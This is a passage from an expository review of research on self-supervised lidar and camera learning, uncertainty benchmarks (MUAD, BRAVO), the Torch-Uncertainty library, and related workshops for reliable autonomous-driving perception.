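Bursuc's papers with Sautier and Vobecky are about learning without labels, not uncertainty estimation. They relate to reliability because labelled data cover only part of what a car meets, and filling the gaps by hand is expensive. *Drive&Segment* (Vobecky, Hurych and colleagues, 2022) reports that marking every pixel of one urban image by hand takes 1.5 to 3 hours. At that rate, labelling the roughly 7,000 images used to train the paper's own method would have taken 10,500 to 21,000 hours. Cars with cameras and lidar record unlabelled data as they drive, so a network that can learn from these recordings can train on a much wider range of streets, weather and objects.

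### SLidR and ScaLR: teaching a lidar network from camera images

Labelling lidar data is also slow, but researchers already had good image networks trained without labels. *Image-to-Lidar Self-Supervised Distillation for Autonomous Driving Data* (Sautier, Puy and colleagues, CVPR 2022) presents SLidR, a method that transfers what such a network has learned to a lidar network. It uses a form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another.

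SLidR uses camera images and lidar scans taken at the same moment. An algorithm divides each image into superpixels, small regions of similar colour that usually belong to a single object. Because the positions of the sensors are known, SLidR computes where each lidar point falls in the image and groups the points that land in the same region. It averages the image network's features over the region's pixels, and the lidar network's features over the region's points. The image network stays frozen while the lidar network learns to make the two averages match.

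Matching alone would allow a useless solution in which every region gets the same features. SLidR therefore uses a contrastive loss, which also requires each group of points to match its own region better than any other. If f is the feature vector of a group of points, g that of its own region and g′ that of any region in the batch, including its own, the loss for that group is:

**loss = −log [ exp(f·g/τ) / Σ exp(f·g′/τ) ]**

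The product f·g measures similarity, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, suppose τ = 0.5, the logarithm is natural, and a group of points on a car has a similarity of 0.9 to its own region and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the first two similarities are swapped, so that the points match the wrong region best, the loss rises to 1.77.

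Most lidar points lie on the road near the car, so a point-by-point loss would give little weight to a distant cyclist. SLidR instead compares regions and gives each one equal weight. Averaging over a region also reduces the effect of points that land on the wrong pixel because something moved or blocked one sensor's view. In a test of the features, comparing regions instead of points raised the segmentation score from 36.6% to 39.2%.

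To measure the benefit, Sautier and colleagues then trained the lidar network further on different shares of the labels in nuScenes, a driving dataset. The table compares its segmentation scores (%) with those of a network that started from random weights.

| Share of labels used | Random start | After SLidR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.3 | 39.0 | 8.7 |
| 5% | 47.7 | 52.2 | 4.5 |
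| 10% | 56.6 | 58.8 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 64.8 | 66.2 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 74.2 | 74.6 | 0.4 |

SLidR therefore helps most when labels are scarce and adds almost nothing when they are plentiful. Even when labels are scarce, it only partly makes up for the missing ones, since a network trained from scratch on 5% of the labels still did better than SLidR with 1%.

According to the paper, the method has two weaknesses. In poor light, the regions may not follow real objects. The loss also gives the lidar network conflicting targets when two regions look alike, such as two parts of the road, because the network must match one and differ from the other even though their image features are nearly the same.

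ScaLR, which appeared at CVPR in 2024, removes this conflict. In *Three Pillars improving Vision Foundation Model Distillation for Lidar*, Puy, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) dropped both the regions and the contrast between them, and trained the lidar network to reproduce, at each point, the features of the matching pixel. Sautier and Bursuc were among the eight authors. With one lidar network, this simpler loss raised the score from 54.1% to 56.7%, but the paper is mainly about the effect of scale.

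The researchers froze the trained lidar network and used labels only to train one final linear layer, so the score mainly reflects what the network learned without labels. On nuScenes, a larger and better image network raised this score from 54.4% to 61.6%. Tripling the width of the lidar network raised it to 66.8%, and training longer with smaller batches raised it to 67.8%. The best earlier method had reached 45.0%, and a fully supervised network reached 78.7%.

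Adding data from three other lidar sensors did not change the nuScenes score, but it raised the score on another dataset, SemanticKITTI, from 43.1% to 55.8%. Pretraining on unlabelled data also made the network more reliable when conditions changed. Puy and colleagues trained the pretrained network further on nuScenes labels, then tested it on data from a lidar not used in any of its training. It scored 59.1%, against 54.0% for a network without the pretraining. Under eight kinds of simulated disturbance to the nuScenes data, it averaged 65.7%, against 63.5% without pretraining. These tests measured accuracy, not whether the network was less confident where it was wrong.

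Pretraining raised the score from 35.2% to about 51% with 1% of the nuScenes labels, but brought no improvement with all of them. Puy and colleagues claim that scale and varied data matter more than the choice of distillation method, and do not claim that their own method is better than its rivals.

### Drive&Segment and POP-3D: from lidar to images and text

Vobecky's Drive&Segment works in the opposite direction from SLidR and uses lidar to teach an image network. Objects on a street usually stand apart from one another, which makes them easier to separate by distance than by colour. The method, presented at ECCV in 2022, has four steps:

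1. An algorithm removes the ground from each lidar scan and groups the remaining points into likely objects. The method projects these groups into the camera image and fills the gaps between the points.
2. An image network trained without labels computes features for each object. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into 30 groups, which serve as provisional classes.
3. A teacher network learns to predict these classes from the pixels that lidar covered, and then predicts a class for every pixel in the image.
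4. Within each lidar object, the most common predicted class replaces the others. A student network then learns from these corrected maps.

Once trained, the student network needs only a camera. Vobecky and colleagues trained it on the Waymo Open dataset and tested it on Cityscapes, using labels only to match its groups to real classes. It scored 21.8%, compared with 15.8% for the best earlier method, but part of that gain came from a newer type of network. With the older type, Drive&Segment scored 19.5%. Lidar clearly helped, since the teacher scored 20.4% with it and 15.8% when objects were outlined from colour and texture alone.

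On night-time images from Dark Zurich, Drive&Segment's student model scored 14.2%, about a third below its Cityscapes score. The earlier method scored 4.6%, a drop of about 70%. Both scores are far too low for a car to rely on.

Some of the errors come from using lidar. Lidar gets no return from the sky, so the network never learns to segment the sky. Roads, pavements and grass can be equally flat, which makes them hard to separate by shape. Very sparse lidar would also give poor object outlines. Separately, clustering sometimes splits one real class into several groups. A journal version, *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation of Urban Scenes via Cross-Modal Distillation*, appeared in January 2025.

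*POP-3D* (Vobecky, Siméoni and colleagues, 2024), presented at NeurIPS in 2023, predicts a three-dimensional scene from the images of six cameras around a car. It divides the surrounding space into 80,000 boxes, called voxels, each about a metre across. One part of the network predicts whether each voxel is empty or occupied, and another gives each voxel a list of 512 numbers that the system can compare with text.

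Both parts learn without manual 3D labels. Lidar points show which voxels are occupied. The features for text search come from MaskCLIP+, an image network built on CLIP, which places images and text in a common feature space. For each lidar point that a camera also captures, POP-3D learns to predict MaskCLIP+'s features at the matching pixel. Once trained, it needs neither lidar nor a fixed list of classes. A user can type "black hatchback", and the system ranks the occupied voxels by how well they match the phrase.

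The researchers tested this search on 63 examples. POP-3D reached an average precision of 18.4%, compared with 14.9% for MaskCLIP+ features transferred directly to the lidar points. When labelling voxels by class, it scored about 78% as high as a model trained on manual labels. It misses small objects because its voxels are large, and it processes each moment separately, so it cannot use earlier images to infer what is behind a parked van.

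Text search could help with the sofa on the motorway, because an engineer can search for a sofa even if the training labels don't include one. But someone has to think of searching for it, and POP-3D has no equivalent of ObsNet's error score to flag an object that nobody anticipated.

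## 2022 to 2026: datasets, software and workshops

Researchers testing whether a network can detect the unexpected need images in which they know exactly what is unexpected. Real images of dangerous scenes are scarce and slow to label, so Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) used computer-rendered images in *MUAD*. Bursuc was one of the eight authors, and another worked at Anyverse, a synthetic data company.

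### MUAD: known causes of failure

MUAD (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving) has 10,413 street images with labels for segmentation, distance estimation and object detection. The 3,912 training and validation images show only clear weather and leave out nine classes, including trains, bicycles, bears and rubbish bags. The 6,501 test images fall into seven groups, some with one added difficulty and others with several. For example, 1,668 images show unknown objects in clear weather, 602 show severe fog, rain or snow without unknown objects, and 1,421 show unknown objects in severe weather.

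MUAD's design assumes that bad weather causes data uncertainty and that unknown objects cause knowledge uncertainty. The first assumption is debatable because fog can be unfamiliar to a network trained only in clear weather, as well as hiding part of the scene. Bursuc's 2024 slides link such shifts in conditions to knowledge uncertainty, and Franchi, Lafage and colleagues (2025) accept in *Torch-Uncertainty Overview* that a shift can belong to either kind or both. MUAD therefore separates the causes of failure better than it separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

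The table shows how DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network, performed in clear and severe weather, with all figures given as percentages. The false-alarm rates come from images with unknown objects, and the other figures come from images without them.

| Method | Segmentation score (clear / severe) | Calibration error (clear / severe) | False-alarm rate (clear / severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9 / 22.5 | 1.4 / 45.7 | 39.4 / 75.5 |
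| MC Dropout | 65.3 / 27.7 | 1.7 / 38.5 | 45.8 / 67.5 |
| Deep Ensemble | 69.8 / 23.9 | 1.3 / 45.0 | 37.6 / 72.1 |

Calibration was almost perfect in clear weather but very poor in severe weather, where the Deep Ensemble was hardly better than a single network. MC Dropout did best in severe weather but worst in clear weather. Changing the network helped more than either method. A single SegFormer-B0, a small transformer, had a calibration error of 24.0% in severe weather. In distance estimation, the ensemble's error was 5% lower than a single network's in clear weather but 7% higher in severe weather.

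Synthetic images only partly replace real ones for training. A network trained on MUAD scored 16.7% on real street scenes from Cityscapes, compared with 76.8% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Matching MUAD's colours to those of Cityscapes raised the score to 32.1%, about the same as training on a much larger dataset from the video game GTA. Franchi and colleagues argue that MUAD is still useful for comparing methods, because the methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real data. They chose the amounts of rain, snow and fog by eye because they knew of no standard scale.

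### The 2023 challenge

Other groups used MUAD in a competition at an ICCV 2023 workshop. Yu, Zuo and colleagues report in *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) that 73 teams registered and submitted more than 700 results. The public ranking has 19 rows, but one is the organisers' baseline and another has identical scores to it.

Each team submitted maps of predicted classes and confidence. The organisers ranked teams by the chance that a random pixel from an unknown object got lower confidence than a random pixel from a familiar class, so guessing would score 50%. The baseline scored 73.4% and the winners, from Xidian University in China, scored 95.2%. A second Xidian team scored almost the same, with a lower false-alarm rate (15.0% against 17.2%) and a better segmentation score (51.2% against 48.9%).

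The winners combined three recent networks, trained them first on Cityscapes, and added simulated rain, snow and darkness to the training images. They noticed that longer training improved segmentation but made unknown objects harder to detect. They therefore used longer-trained networks to predict the classes and briefly trained ones to estimate confidence, which means a car would have to run both sets.

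Standard uncertainty methods gave smaller gains. A team from Télécom Paris raised the baseline score from 73.4% to only 74.0% with a Deep Ensemble, and to 77.9% with MC Dropout. Combining the two and recalibrating raised it to 83.6%. The top teams also knew which weather conditions to prepare for and simulated them, which made the test easier than one with unexpected conditions.

### BRAVO: a strong pretrained model wins

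Bursuc organised the next challenge, BRAVO, with Tuan-Hung Vu and Eduardo Valle of valeo.ai, for a workshop at ECCV 2024. It drew nearly 100 submissions, according to *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024). Unlike MUAD, it used real images of bad weather and unusual objects, along with Cityscapes photographs altered to include raindrops, lens flare, strange objects or misplaced backgrounds.

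The challenge measured two abilities. The semantic score, S, covers how accurately a model labels familiar pixels and how well its confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. The OOD score, O, covers how well low confidence picks out unknown objects. The final ranking used their harmonic mean:

**BRAVO index = 2 × S × O / (S + O)**

This formula lowers the score of a model that is good at only one of the two. An entry called PhyFea scored 66.3 and 22.5, which average 44.4, but its index was 33.6. Bursuc explains in *The many faces of reliability of visual perception for autonomous driving* that a combined score is useful because peer review seems to reward papers that claim the best result, so researchers are reluctant to report several measures when they might not win on all of them.

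In the first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes, apart from any general pretraining. The main results were:

| Entry | Semantic score | OOD score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer (Eindhoven) | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD (Prague) | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble of three networks (McGill) | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 (organisers' baseline) | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
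| ObsNet (organisers' baseline) | 51.5 | 40.5 | 45.3 |

The winning team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, started with DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. The team added one linear layer to predict the classes and trained the whole network further on Cityscapes. It used no special uncertainty method and took the probability of the most likely class as its measure of confidence.

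Pretraining made a large difference in the team's own tests. The smallest DINOv2 had an index of 69.9, while a transformer of the same size pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet had 54.1. The next two sizes of DINOv2 scored 75.5 and 77.2, but the largest scored slightly lower, at 76.1. The way a team uses a pretrained model matters too, since the original version of PixOOD also used DINOv2 but scored only 53.5.

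Replacing the linear layer with Mask2Former, a more complex component, slightly improved the largest model's segmentation and cut its OOD false-alarm rate from 15.3% to 4.5%. But the model's confidence on familiar pixels became much less reliable, and the index fell to 64.5. Vu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the semantic and OOD scores across all submissions.

The organisers ran ObsNet with an older network, ResNet-101, so the gap between 45.3 and 77.9 reflects the underlying network as well as the method. This weakens ObsNet's low score as evidence against error predictors.

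The second track allowed training on up to seven driving datasets, but its best index was only 62.6. The Eindhoven team has no entry in that track, so comparing the two winners is a poor test of the extra data's effect. Two other teams entered both tracks. One version of PixOOD rose from 59.4 to 60.8 when its makers added a second dataset, while McGill's best result fell from 61.1 to 58.8.

### Torch-Uncertainty: the methods as software

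Torch-Uncertainty began as the package released with Packed-Ensembles and is now a general library of uncertainty methods for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Lafage, Laurent, Firas Gabetni and Franchi published the paper on it in November 2025. Bursuc was not an author, but the library includes two methods he helped develop, Packed-Ensembles and LP-BNN. The paper's list of supported methods omits TRADI, LDU and ABNN.

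The library handles classification, regression, segmentation and the prediction of a quantity, such as distance, for every pixel. It provides 26 performance measures and hosts the official version of MUAD. Users can combine methods, for example by building an ensemble of networks that each use MC Dropout. During training, the library saves the best version of a network for each measure, because the most accurate version may not be the best calibrated.

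Lafage and colleagues also used it to compare methods. The next table gives some of their results for a transformer on ImageNet and for a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on MUAD. The ImageNet false-alarm rates are for images very unlike the training data. MIMO is a method that takes little compute and trains one network to process several inputs at once. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet false-alarm rate | MUAD segmentation score | MUAD calibration error | MUAD false-alarm rate |
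|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7 | 37.9 | 71.6 | 0.5 | 57.2 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.2 | 38.6 | 71.9 | 1.9 | 53.0 |
| MIMO | 80.6 | 42.3 | 71.0 | 0.4 | 59.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | – | – | 64.9 | 2.7 | 48.0 |
| Deep Ensemble | 82.2 | 33.1 | 74.9 | 1.6 | 51.4 |

On ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles was worse than a single network on both measures. On MUAD, it detected unknown objects almost as well as the Deep Ensemble while using a quarter of the Deep Ensemble's weights, but its segmentation was barely better than the single network's. The researchers suspect its members were too small and suggest making them wider. BatchEnsemble had the lowest false-alarm rate on MUAD and the worst segmentation. The Deep Ensemble was best on most measures, but the single network and MIMO were better calibrated on MUAD.

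Packed-Ensembles looks better on time series. On six of these datasets, it had a lower false-alarm rate than the Deep Ensemble, and it was more accurate on four, with about a quarter of the arithmetic. However, the Deep Ensemble did unusually badly on these datasets, and a single network was more accurate on five of the six. The same table lists an accuracy of 100% for MC Dropout on one dataset, which is probably a mistake because every other method scored between 72% and 79%.

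The paper doesn't report numbers of users or downloads, so it doesn't show how widely the library is used. Its comparison of software gives some evidence that individual methods have spread. Two libraries by other developers, BLiTZ and Bayesian-Torch, also offer LP-BNN, but none of the other five libraries compared offers Packed-Ensembles. Franchi and colleagues also used their library to teach at the French AI conference PFIA in July 2025, where they showed how to turn a simple digit classifier into an ensemble by replacing its layers.

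### Workshops and tutorials

Both challenges were part of the Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV) workshop series. Its fifth edition was scheduled for 8 or 9 September 2026, during the ECCV conference (UNCV Workshop, 2026). Bursuc, Franchi and Vu were among the nine organisers. The other six worked outside the Paris group, at NVIDIA and at universities in Finland, Sweden, Singapore and Turkey.

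The subject of the *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision* (UNCV) workshop has widened. Its 2024 description emphasised Bayesian deep learning, better measures of uncertainty and images with more than one plausible interpretation, but did not mention generative AI. In 2025, the workshop at CVPR called the subject "more crucial than ever" because of generative AI.

The 2026 call for papers listed 16 topics (Pilzer, 2026, *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification*). Five of the first six concern large pretrained models, models that combine images or video with language, invented content in those models' answers, image and video generators, and recognition without a fixed list of classes. Driving, OOD detection and Bayesian methods still appear further down. The list shows what the organisers hoped to receive, which may differ from what researchers submitted.

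Bursuc also helped give two conference tutorials. The first, *The Many Faces of Reliability of Deep Learning for Real-World Deployment* (ICCV 2023), was meant to bring together researchers who had studied different kinds of failure separately. Bursuc spoke on uncertainty and new kinds of ensemble, and on monitoring a model's performance. Endemann (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offered Sharon Li's talk from the tutorial as a teaching resource at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. This is only a small sign of wider use, because Li works at the same university.

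Bursuc gave the introduction at the second tutorial on 30 September 2024, and ECCV (2024) lists Franchi as the contact for it. Franchi had given another tutorial earlier that year, which RSIP Vision's *WACV 2024 Daily* (2024) previewed.

### Would bigger models or more data be enough?

In the 2024 introduction, Bursuc questioned whether bigger models or more data would be enough and argued for uncertainty estimation, though he did not claim that it would be enough by itself. The earlier slides on driving recommend several imperfect layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. They also suggest using image generators to create tests, for example by adding heavy fog to a labelled photograph while keeping its labels, or by adding a person who has fallen in the road.

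The best objection to this work comes from Bursuc's own BRAVO challenge, where a strong pretrained model with ordinary confidence scores easily beat both a conventional ensemble and ObsNet. Researchers might therefore achieve more by improving general-purpose models than by inventing uncertainty methods. Vu and colleagues partly agree, writing that the results may temporarily shift attention towards training more robust pretrained models.

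They reply that the best result was still far from perfect and that larger models brought no clear benefit. The winner's errors support them, since a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled familiar pixels would also accept 38.8% of the wrongly labelled ones. They conclude that progress requires both better pretrained models and better ways of using them.

Pretraining and special methods can also work together. Google Research's *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* presents Plex, a set of extensions that make large pretrained models more reliable. In the Torch-Uncertainty benchmark, the ImageNet transformer had already trained on 13 million images, but a Deep Ensemble of three still lowered the false-alarm rate modestly, from 37.9% to 33.1%, using three times the computation.

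Specialists in Bayesian methods have debated the same question. The 2024 Dagstuhl seminar *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* examined what their methods can add to large-scale deep learning. Its 2025 successor at MBZUAI, which had the same title, started from the view that large systems often cannot estimate their own uncertainty in a calibrated way. The organisers have an interest in that view, and BRAVO offers some evidence against it, because the winning model had a calibration error of only 2.0% without any special calibration. Although well calibrated on average, the model was still confident in many of its mistakes. The published BRAVO results do not include DINOv2 combined with ObsNet, LDU or ABNN, so they do not show how many of those mistakes such methods could catch.
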